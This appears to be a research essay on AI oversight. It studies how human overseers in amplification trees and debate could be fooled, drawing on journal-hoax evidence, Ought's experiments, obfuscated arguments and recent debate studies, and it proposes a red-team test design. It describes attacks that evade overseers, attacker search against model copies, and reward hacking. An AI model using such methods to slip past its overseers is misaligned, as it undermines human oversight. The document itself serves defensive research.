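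The objection shows only that such attacks are possible, and they may still be hard to find. Overseers might also refuse to apply rules that seem to have no purpose. However, William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, added that small questions could make these attacks harder to notice. Somebody who read only one rule would probably miss a program that they might recognise from the whole document. Smaller questions could therefore make each overseer safer but the tree as a whole less safe.

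Hoaxes understate this risk, because a referee gives an opinion on a paper and does not carry out instructions in it.

### The cost of losing context

Christiano's argument that splitting improves security depends on discarding information. He treats a question as complex if people choosing questions at random would rarely arrive at it. He hopes overseers can break any question complex enough to contain an attack into pieces too simple to contain one.

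A subquestion tends to be simple if many larger questions could lead to it. "When did [a] happen?" might come from a question about the causes of the Great Depression or one about the consequences of the Spanish flu. Christiano assumes that half of all random questions come from picking a larger question at random and then picking one of its N subquestions. The rest of the argument goes as follows:

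1. If µ(Q) is the probability of picking the larger question Q, the probability of reaching one of its subquestions in this way is µ(Q) ÷ 2N. The 2 is there because people use this method half of the time.
2. Several larger questions may lead to the same subquestion, so we add their probabilities. The subquestion's own probability is at least that total divided by 2N.
3. If each question has 16 subquestions, 2N is 32. The subquestion is sure to be simpler than the original if all the larger questions that lead to it are together more than 32 times as likely as the original.

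Since 32 is 2^5, the subquestion has to leave out about 5 bits of information about the original question. The overseer is safer when she cannot guess the purpose of the subquestion.

That seriously handicaps anyone looking for errors. The *BMJ*'s referees had the whole paper and were still worse at noticing errors about the study's context. In the stem cell report that Cole and colleagues gave to readers, patients who had died appeared to return for check-ups. An overseer who saw only the check-ups would have no reason to object.

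In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders calls an overseer "high bandwidth" if she has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as she can. A "low bandwidth" overseer can receive only inputs from a limited set. Christiano thinks a set of 10^8 inputs, which corresponds to about 10 words of ordinary English, would probably be safe, while a set of 10^30, or about 38 words, would probably be unsafe.

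A high-bandwidth overseer works much more like a referee, but Saunders warns that an attack that corrupted one copy of the overseer could easily spread to others. He believes Christiano's plan depends on low-bandwidth overseers, and became more nervous about it when he realised this.

Designers could in principle replace a low-bandwidth overseer with a table listing her response to every possible input. A team of such overseers could therefore do only the tasks that a team of such tables could do. The table would also let designers check her responses in advance, if there were few enough of them. At 30 seconds per response, 100 people working full-time could check 100 million responses in about five years, but 10^30 would be too many for anyone to check.

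Splitting can also prevent overseers from using what they know. Saunders reports this objection from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has often commented on Christiano's proposals. People have a lot of knowledge that they can apply to a whole task but can't break into explicit steps. In Wei Dai's example, a translator may know how a French sentence should sound in English without being able to say which rules she followed.

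Christiano accepts that a tree would translate worse if nobody read the whole sentence. After enough splitting, he says, it might only be able to recommend that the user consult a dictionary. He thinks this could be acceptable if the tree learned to safely use outside experts, such as human translators. But the tree would then need some way to check what those experts said.

Christiano is more hopeful about recognising pictures. He played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what an image shows. A player who says it is a cat because of its pointy ears has to support this with simpler claims about lines and angles, until the judge can settle the dispute by looking at one pixel. He thinks the honest player can win quite easily. Three rounds are very little evidence, though, and a picture is easier to break into simple claims than a judgement about whether a clinical trial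 was well designed.

Splitting may help the overseer catch errors that a person can check within one small question, since it gives her a definite task. Hoaxes understate her vulnerability to errors that depend on context or expertise, because the referees who missed such errors had advantages that she would lack.

### Ought's experiments with human trees

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether people could judge answers about texts they could not read in full. In the experiments described in its *What we do and why* (2019), a judge had to decide what a music review said about an album, but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts could read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a wrong answer.

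The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to another judge, who had to choose between the two experts' answers under the same limit. This continued until a judge could choose without asking anything further. The experts could argue for whatever they liked, but could not misquote the review.

Ought had not shown that this worked reliably. Even skilled judges made avoidable mistakes, so Ought began to explore giving the same question to several people and having them vote. The trees also grew very large. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 subquestions for more than two months without reaching an answer.

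Ought (2020) then tried a simpler design using film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a review and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and quotations. A different expert added quotations that seemed to count against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged every step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

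The table shows the results for 49 claims under two rules for passing a step. The 25th percentile is the value below which a quarter of the judges' estimates fell, so both rules give more weight to sceptical judges.

| Rule for passing a step | False claims passed | True claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile above 50% | 9 of 25 (36%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| 1st percentile above 23% | 1 of 25 (4%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |

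The result under the stricter rule looks encouraging, but Ought chose that rule after seeing the data, and the results changed a lot depending on the rule. Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance, so seeing the arguments helped. The experiment could not establish whether arguments divided into smaller steps helped more than single-step arguments.

For eight of the nine false claims that passed under the first rule, judges had failed to notice that important evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached people around the world despite China's ban on the film. The supporting claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited it was spreading. There was no claim that the politics excited him, and in fact he cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert couldn't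 point out the gap because no quotation from the review would show that evidence was missing.

Other mistakes arose because short quotations left out the rest of the review. In one case, the words "kids" and "brats" seemed to support a claim that a film was about high-school students. Details elsewhere suggested the characters were older, but those details were too scattered for the opposing expert to fit into one short quotation.

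A reader with the whole review would have had a better chance of avoiding these mistakes, which suggests that hoaxes understate the danger of small questions. But the evidence is limited. Commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), Wei Dai said that the results did not seem very conclusive, and that he could not find any later results although Ought had talked about doing more experiments.

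### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Better judges might have noticed the missing evidence in Ought's experiment. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a problem that would remain even if judges made no mistakes about the steps they checked. They were studying debate, in which two people or AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. A dishonest debater could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate.

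Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that mathematicians know is not prime but that nobody has managed to factor. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

At least one of the first two claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is extremely hard, so a failure to find the flaw means very little. But the debaters also constructed obfuscated arguments about physics, which were much harder to tell from honest ones.

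The dishonest debater builds his argument by picking a claim that would probably be true if his answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He uses the claim to support his answer, then supports the claim with another one chosen the same way. After many rounds, he either is defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything. Questioning him doesn't expose the flaw, because he doesn't know where it is either.

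Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them is false, and the tree can check only 50, chosen at random. The chance of checking the false step is 5%, so even overseers who never miss a false step they check would find nothing wrong 95% of the time. They would also find nothing wrong with a sound argument of the same length, so when they found nothing wrong, they could not safely accept or reject the argument.

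Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if it is short enough for us to find a single flaw in it, or robust enough that it is wrong only if it has many flaws. They believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments, and that the problem may limit amplification as well as debate.

Later theoretical work has tried to get around this. A 2025 paper from AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains that in existing forms of recursive debate a dishonest debater can, with little computation, force an honest one to solve a much harder problem, and it proposes new rules to avoid this. But a proof about a formal model of debate does not establish how often human judges would make mistakes.

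None of the hoaxes tested referees on a flaw like this. The *BMJ* researchers knew where every planted error was, and an attentive referee could have found one by reading the paper. The hoaxes therefore make an overseer look less vulnerable to long arguments than she is, and missing fewer errors in individual steps would do little to help her.

### Separate checkers and copies

In the *BMJ* training trial, 24% of the control group did not recommend rejecting the second paper. If three checkers each miss 24% of bad inputs and their mistakes are independent, all three miss a bad input 1.4% of the time (0.24 × 0.24 × 0.24). If the checkers are identical copies, they make the same mistakes, so all three miss a bad input 24% of the time.

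The benefit of separate checkers also depends on how many must object before the system stops an input. In the table, each checker is assumed to wrongly flag 5% of sound inputs.

| Checkers | Bad inputs let through | Sound inputs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 24% | 5% |
| Three independent, one objection is enough | 1.4% | 14% |
| Three independent, two must object | 15% | 0.7% |
| Three identical copies, either rule | 24% | 5% |

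Christiano uses the term reliability amplification for combining overseers who each fail occasionally into a group that fails less often. Without it, a large tree could be much less reliable than the people in it. If an answer depends on ten overseers who each fail 1% of the time, at least one of them fails almost 10% of the time.

He suggests having three overseers discuss a decision, propose an answer each and then vote. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, at least two fail only about 0.03% of the time. That figure is close to the best case, because one bad overseer may still persuade the other two. The good overseers also have to recognise each other's answers as good. Voting achieves nothing if, for example, there are 99 acceptable answers and one bad one, and nobody can tell them apart.

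This method helps with random lapses. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might want to wreck the project, and other copies of him would probably not have the same urge at the same time. But he points out that if a clever argument would corrupt him, showing it to ten copies of him would corrupt all ten.

Voting can even make an attack more effective. Copies of H′ may answer the same question differently if designers build some randomness into its responses. Suppose an attack makes each copy fail 90% of the time. A majority of three copies then fails 97% of the time.

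Using different models does not necessarily solve this. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined groups of reward models, which learn to predict what people will prefer. Combining them did not eliminate reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what people want, because all the reward models made similar errors. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers whether whole safety techniques fail independently or together, and recommends combining techniques that differ in important ways.

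Groups of people can have the same problem, because people tend to make many errors in the same direction. Judges in Ought's film review experiment disagreed widely, but on most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even for claims that the experts had written to be false. Asking more judges would have made the average more precise without correcting this bias. Giving more weight to the sceptical judges reduced the number of false claims that passed.

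Two referees and an editor are more independent than copies of H′, but less independent than the 1.4% figure requires. They may have similar training, and the editor normally reads the referees' reports before deciding. Some errors are also hard for everyone. Suppose each checker misses 4% of easy errors and 44% of hard ones, and half of the errors are hard. The average miss rate is still 24%, but all three checkers miss an error 4.3% of the time, even if they never speak to each other. Nearly all of those misses are hard errors, which are the ones an attacker would choose.

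Hoaxes understate the vulnerability of a tree built from copies of H′. A hoaxer usually has to mislead more than one person to get a paper past two referees and an editor, whereas an input that reliably fools H′ can fool every copy of it. Designers could recruit people with different expertise and train a separate model on each, but they would have to pay for more training examples and could not assume that the models' mistakes were independent.

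### When refusing is expensive

A journal loses little by rejecting a sound paper, because it has plenty of others to publish and the author can submit elsewhere. An overseer can also refuse to answer, but the people or models above her may need the answer.

Suppose a tree needs answers to 100 subquestions and gives up if any overseer refuses. Even without an attack, a small rate of mistaken refusals makes the tree much more likely to give up.

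| Sound subquestions wrongly refused | Chance that the tree finishes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |

Trees in the film review experiment averaged 4.2 steps, and the more lenient of the two rules rejected half of the true claims. If each step had the same independent chance of being wrongly rejected, that chance would be about 15%, and only 4% of sound arguments with 20 steps would pass. The judges were only partly responsible, since Ought found that mistakes by the experts who built the arguments had contributed substantially to eight of the 12 wrong rejections.

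A designer can make refusals less damaging by letting the tree continue without the missing answer, split the question differently or send it to another overseer. But each new attempt gives an attacker another chance. If each overseer independently has a 24% chance of missing an attack, and the tree tries new overseers until one accepts the input, the attack has a 56% chance of getting through within three attempts.

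An attacker may also want the tree to refuse. An intruder who added suspicious but harmless text to thousands of log lines could stop the tree from finishing its report, or persuade its operators to make it less cautious. A hoaxer gains nothing from a rejection, so hoaxes provide no evidence about this kind of attack.

Hoaxes can overstate or understate the effect of refusals, depending on the journal. A journal that depends on authors' fees has a reason to accept papers, so Bohannon's acceptance rate probably overstates the vulnerability of an overseer who can refuse freely. Selective journals can reject a nonsense paper because it seems dull or unsuitable, without noticing that it is nonsense. An overseer cannot refuse most of her questions for such reasons, so a hoax that fails at a selective journal makes checkers look better than they are.

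### Correcting mistakes later

Publication gives other people a chance to find an error, as the graduate student did with "When Contact Changes Minds". Journals can then correct or retract the paper, though other researchers may already have relied on it.

A tree can pass an answer upwards and act on it within seconds. If an overseer mistakes a break-in for routine maintenance, a later correction will not recover the stolen data. Designers can delay actions that are hard to reverse and have somebody check them first, but the delay removes some of the benefit of a fast system.

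Distillation makes some mistakes harder to undo. If X learns from a bad answer, it may repeat the mistake on similar questions, and deleting that answer will not change what X has learned. The designers would have to retrain X or return to an earlier version. If they had discarded the records along with the tree, they might also be unable to trace the mistake.

Designers have an advantage over journals once they find an attack. They can store every question and answer, search the records for similar cases, and train H′ to recognise the attack. If the training works, it strengthens every copy at once, whereas a journal would have to train its referees one by one. Someone judging from hoaxes would therefore overestimate the lasting harm from an attack that designers discover before the tree has acted on it, but underestimate the harm from one that nobody notices until X has learned from it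 or the tree has done something its operators cannot reverse.

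## Estimating an overseer's vulnerability and testing it directly

Before training, the *BMJ*'s referees missed 71% of the major errors that researchers had planted. An overseer could have a warning that the referees lacked, but she might also face an attacker who can try again after failing. Adjusting the 71% for each difference can show the direction and strength of its effect, and gives a rough idea of how the effects combine. The result isn't a forecast of how often an attack would succeed, because the researchers didn't optimize the planted errors to escape notice.

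### A worked estimate

1. On the first paper, referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%, so they missed 71%.
2. The odds of finding an error were 2.58 to 6.42, or about 0.4.
3. In the code-review experiment by Braz and colleagues, an instruction to look for security flaws multiplied the odds of detection by about eight. If a warning did the same for an overseer, her odds would rise to about 3.2. She would then find 76% of errors and miss 24%.
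4. If each of an attacker's tries has an independent 24% chance of success, at least one succeeds 42% of the time with two tries, 66% with four and 74% with five.

Five tries are therefore enough to cancel the benefit of the warning.

The last step assumes that the attacker faces no penalty for failing. If the operators shut out anyone whose input an overseer caught, the attacker would have to succeed on the first try, and the chance of success would stay at 24%. An attacker who practises on a private copy of H′ can fail there without being shut out.

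The starting point also depends on what we count. In the trial by Schroter and colleagues, 70% of the referees who went on to review at least one more paper correctly recommended rejecting the first, compared with 58% of those who dropped out. Counting verdicts therefore gives a miss rate between 30% and 42%, although the same people read the same paper.

The table gives the attacker's chance of at least one success under different assumptions. The 1.7-fold gain is closer to the evidence on referees than the eightfold gain, because it is the gain that home study produced in errors found in the second *BMJ* paper.

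| Starting point | Gain in the odds of detection | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed (71%) | None | 71% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Errors missed (71%) | 1.7 times | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Errors missed (71%) | 8 times | 24% | 74% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| Wrong verdicts (30%) | None | 30% | 83% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Wrong verdicts (30%) | 8 times | 5% | 23% | 65% | 99.5% |

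For a single try, the starting point and the warning together change the attacker's chance of success from 71% to 5%. But the number of independent tries has the largest effect. Even in the bottom row, going from one try to 100 raises the chance from 5% to 99.5%.

These figures assume that the tries are independent. If five inputs use only two different tricks, the chance in the third row falls from 74% to 42%. A designer therefore needs to know how many different ideas an attacker can try, and hoaxes provide almost no information about that.

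### How such an estimate goes wrong

Multiplying effects that overlap makes an overseer look safer than she is. In the code-review experiment, developers who had both the instruction and the tailored checklist had 9.7 times the control group's odds of finding an error. Someone who mistook this for the effect of the checklist alone, and multiplied it by 8.4, the unrounded gain from the instruction, would predict that developers with both would find 92% of the errors. The developers actually found 57%. An experimenter can detect an overlap like this only by testing the measures together as well as separately.

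Error counts and verdicts are also easy to confuse, because both are percentages. On the second *BMJ* paper, home study multiplied the odds of finding a major error by about 1.7 but the odds of recommending rejection by about 3.6. On the third paper, 91% of the home-study group and 74% of the control group recommended rejection, even though the difference in errors found was no longer significant. We therefore can't infer the gain in one measure from the gain in the other. The bottom row of the table is the least reliable because it applies a gain in errors found to a rate of wrong verdicts.

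Whether checkers seem to notice errors can depend on the measure used. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. But they revised their own ratings almost as often when the AI was right (17%) as when it was wrong (21%). Counting only revisions would have suggested that the experts could hardly tell planted errors from correct ratings.

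An estimate that treats copies as independent will greatly overstate how well a group does. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to judge whether sentences by Google's Gemini model were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time on average. If their mistakes were independent and the sentences equally difficult, a majority of five people would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority was right 80.6% of the time, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence. Copies of H′ would probably gain even less from voting than these different people did.

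Finally, a bad input may pass without fooling anyone. An editor may accept a hoax without sending it to a referee, and an overseer may press the wrong button. Researchers can check for this by asking people why they accepted the input, or by testing whether a sound version passes any more often than the bad one.

Correct answers need the same scrutiny. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people each answer four difficult questions after talking to a language model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was wrong for one in four. People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, which suggests a miss rate of 62%.

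The researchers then read the 72 conversations. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the right answer. In another 12, people had apparently clicked the wrong option, broken the rules, known the answer already or learned nothing useful. The other 40 people had noticed contradictions in the model's responses or worked out the answer from them. If we count only those 40 as catches, the miss rate is 79%.

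### Designing a direct test

A direct test would give overseers questions with known answers and count how often bad inputs get past them. Using known answers avoids relying on somebody who might fall for the same attack. A designer could organise the test as follows:

1. Experts write questions whose answers they can verify but the overseers cannot look up.
2. For each question, the experts prepare a sound input and several bad ones that resemble it, including an honest mistake and a planted error.
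3. Attackers receive a copy of H′ and use it to search for inputs that lead to a wrong answer. They record how many candidates they try.
4. The experimenters randomly assign overseers to different conditions and mix the bad inputs with sound ones. Each overseer gives a verdict and points to the flaw if she sees one.
5. The designers use the results to improve the overseers' briefing and to retrain H′, then repeat the test.
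6. For the final round, attackers who took no part in the earlier ones produce fresh attacks on the improved overseers.

Testers who ask overseers to point to the flaw can count the errors found as well as the verdicts. Errors found are also easier to score than the quality of a report. In the *BMJ* trial, pairs of researchers agreed closely on how many planted errors a referee had found (a correlation of 0.91), while pairs of editors agreed less well on the quality of the report (0.65).

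The conditions worth varying are the ones that differ most between referees and overseers.

| Condition | Settings to compare | What the comparison could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | None; one at the start; one with every question | Whether a warning improves judgement, and whether it wears off |
| Briefing | None; practice on known attacks | Whether practice helps against unfamiliar attacks |
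| Pay | A flat wage; a bonus for catches with a deduction for false alarms | Whether money makes people more accurate or only more suspicious |
| Time | Two minutes; 20 minutes | Whether more time exposes a bad argument or lets it persuade |
| Fragment size | Ten words; a paragraph; the whole document | Whether small fragments block more attacks than they hide errors |
| Search effort | The first candidate; the best of 100; the best of 10,000 | How quickly the miss rate rises as attackers search harder |

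Random assignment is important because a second look can help people even without a warning. Braz and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which many developers who had missed a security flaw found it once they learned that one was present. They were all reading the code for a second time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the information from the effect of rereading.

An experimenter can vary six conditions without running six experiments. Roughly 240 judgements of bad inputs in each group give about an 80% chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 24% from one of 14%. If half of the overseers receive a warning and a separately chosen half receive a bonus, the experimenter can use the same 480 judgements to study both. Testing whether a warning works better with a bonus than without one would take many more judgements.

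Rare attacks take much longer to study. If only one input in 1,000 is bad, overseers have to read 480,000 inputs to judge 480 bad ones. At 30 seconds each, that takes 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. A designer could test most conditions with frequent attacks and use rare ones only to check whether the best combination still works.

The bad inputs should resemble the sound ones in everything except the flaw, because other differences can change how many errors people find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 referees each read one of two versions of a paper, which differed only in whether the main result was positive or showed no difference. Referees found more errors in the no-difference version. If most of a test's bad inputs had exciting conclusions and most of its sound ones did not, the miss rate would partly reflect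 the conclusions rather than the overseer's ability to find flaws.

The experts also have to check that the supposedly sound inputs are free of errors. For *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people reviewed 25 apparent false alarms by AI judges that were looking for factual errors. In 22 cases the judge had found a real error other than the one the experimenters were tracking. Two more were labelling mistakes and one was unclear, so none was definitely a false alarm. A test that skipped this check could penalise the most careful overseers for finding real errors.

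The final round should use new attacks because the designers will have trained H′ and briefed the overseers on the old ones, so good results on those might reflect only memory. The attackers should also know about the new briefing, as a real attacker might. If the overseers fail and the designers make further changes, the next test needs another set of new attacks, because repeating the same round until the system passes would turn the test into more practice.

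### What a run of failed attacks would prove

If an overseer withstands n random, independent attacks in a test, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate of similar attacks at about 3/n. This bound is the success rate p at which n failures in a row have a 5% chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

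The bound is 1% after 300 failures and 0.1% after 3,000. After 100 million, the number of random questions that Christiano would trust not to contain an attack, it is three in 100 million. Even with that bound, a tree that answered a billion similar questions a year could face up to 30 successful attacks in that time.

The rule applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the test questions, not to inputs found by search. Suppose an overseer fails on one random question in ten billion. A test with 100 million random questions would miss this weakness 99% of the time. An attacker with detailed feedback from H′ might still find it quickly.

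A designer could apply the rule to whole searches instead of single inputs. If 30 independent teams each tried 10,000 candidates and none succeeded, the upper bound on such a team's success rate would be about 10%. This bound is more useful, but it covers only teams with similar skill, access to H′ and search effort, and not an attacker who could try a billion candidates or a model trained for months to win the overseer's approval.

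### The cost of Christiano's test

At Christiano's rate of 200,000 questions a year, one person would need 500 years to write 100 million. If deliberate selection speeds up the search 10 to 1,000 times, as he guesses, the equivalent test would take between half a person-year and 50 person-years. A large AI company could afford even 50 person-years.

The estimate covers the time needed to write the questions. Christiano assumes the overseer would have to see only the promising ones. If she had to examine each question carefully, the cost would be far higher. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid freelancers $17.50 per question for about 20 minutes of research. At that price, 100 million questions would cost $1.75 billion. If selection left between 100,000 and ten million questions, the cost would be between $1.75 million and $175 million.

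Most of the uncertainty comes from the guess about selection. A designer could test that guess by training a copy of H′ to fail on several secret phrases of known rarity, then counting how many questions a team needs to find them. If random writing would produce a phrase once in 100,000 questions and the team found it in 2,000, selection would have sped up the search by a factor of about 50. People's real weaknesses may be harder or easier to guess than secret phrases, but the estimate would at least be based on a measurement.

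No such test could reach 10^30 questions, the number at which Christiano expects an overseer to be unsafe. A computer that wrote a million questions every second would need about 3 × 10^16 years to write them all. Testers can therefore look for common attacks and those that a particular search can find, but they can't rule out every rare one.

### Sandwiching experiments and other recent studies

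Several recent studies include parts of this design. Sandwiching experiments are the closest in purpose. In these, non-experts supervise a model on a task they could not do alone, and experts check the result. The name comes from the model's ability, which lies between that of the non-experts and the experts. The supervision method has worked if the non-experts get results almost as good as expert supervision would produce.

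Ajeya Cotra proposed the idea in 2021. Bowman and colleagues tested it the following year and found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people did worse when they exchanged more than one message with the model. One possible explanation is that people answered what they already knew and trusted the model for the rest. That strategy improves scores when the model is usually right but offers no protection against a model that tries to mislead.

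A more recent experiment is closer to an amplification tree. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, split the planning of a website into a tree of small decisions. For each decision, the user could choose between options, rank them, or answer that they didn't know or didn't care. Plans written by GPT-5 met 67% of the requirements with the tree, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation.

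In the main experiment, however, a language model played the user and another model replaced the expert. The planning model could be wrong about what the user wanted, but nobody was trying to deceive the user. The result suggests that small questions can help people express what they want, but the experiment didn't test whether such questions make attacks easier to catch.

Recchia and colleagues told their human participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", which warned them of mistakes but not of deliberate deception. In the first experiment, people who talked to the model were right 71% of the time, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. Telling some of them about a possible £6 bonus made no significant difference. Reading arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall.

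In the second experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each and could research the model's claims online. Research made them more confident in the model's answers even when they were wrong. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check from the same model, and did no better than the others (73% against 74%). An overseer who can look things up may therefore still need someone other than the model to suggest what to check.

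Jain and colleagues also found that people relied too much on an AI assistant that showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong. But even this help stopped working as people gained practice. An hour-long test could therefore give a misleading picture of an overseer who does the job for months.

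Two studies from October 2026 examined debates, in which somebody argues for the wrong answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about unfamiliar science and technology. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. A weighted vote among several human judges was the most accurate, at 65.3%.

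Debate had mixed results when language models acted as judges. In one set-up, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a change that was not statistically significant. These models were not trained to imitate particular people, whereas H′ would be. Still, a designer who had shown that debate helps H would have to test H′ separately.

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing optimized inputs. The researchers wrote debates about detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a human bias, for example by adding jargon, length or logical fallacies. Six language models judged each version. The researchers kept a version if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise generated another. This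 is a small search using models as stand-ins for people, much as an attacker might use H′.

The 369 human judges moved towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A judge otherwise equally likely to choose either suspect would therefore choose the one the rewritten side accused about 59% of the time. The estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. The overall shift occurred despite a $0.50 bonus for a correct answer. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so the question would not act as a warning.

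| Study | Who judged | Source of the bad inputs | Main conditions left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Mostly simulated users | Misunderstandings by the model | Deliberate attacks; human overseers in the main experiment |
| Recchia and colleagues | 192 online participants; 106 freelancers | Ordinary mistakes by the model | Optimized inputs; a warning about deception |
| Jain and colleagues | 475 online raters in the first round | Ordinary mistakes by the model | Optimized inputs |
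| *EduPanel* | Experts | Planted errors | Inputs found by search |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 people, and language models | Debaters with instructions to defend false statements | Debaters trained against the judge |
| Liu and colleagues | 369 online participants | Rewritten arguments that swayed at least one of six models | A warning; different amounts of search |

None of these experiments combined a warning about deliberate attacks with inputs found by search, or measured how the miss rate changes as the search grows. A cheap first step would be to add a warned group to the detective-story experiment. If a warning halved the shift of 8.6 points, researchers would need about 5,200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the rate Liu and colleagues paid, that would cost up to $26,000, before the recruitment platform's fees.
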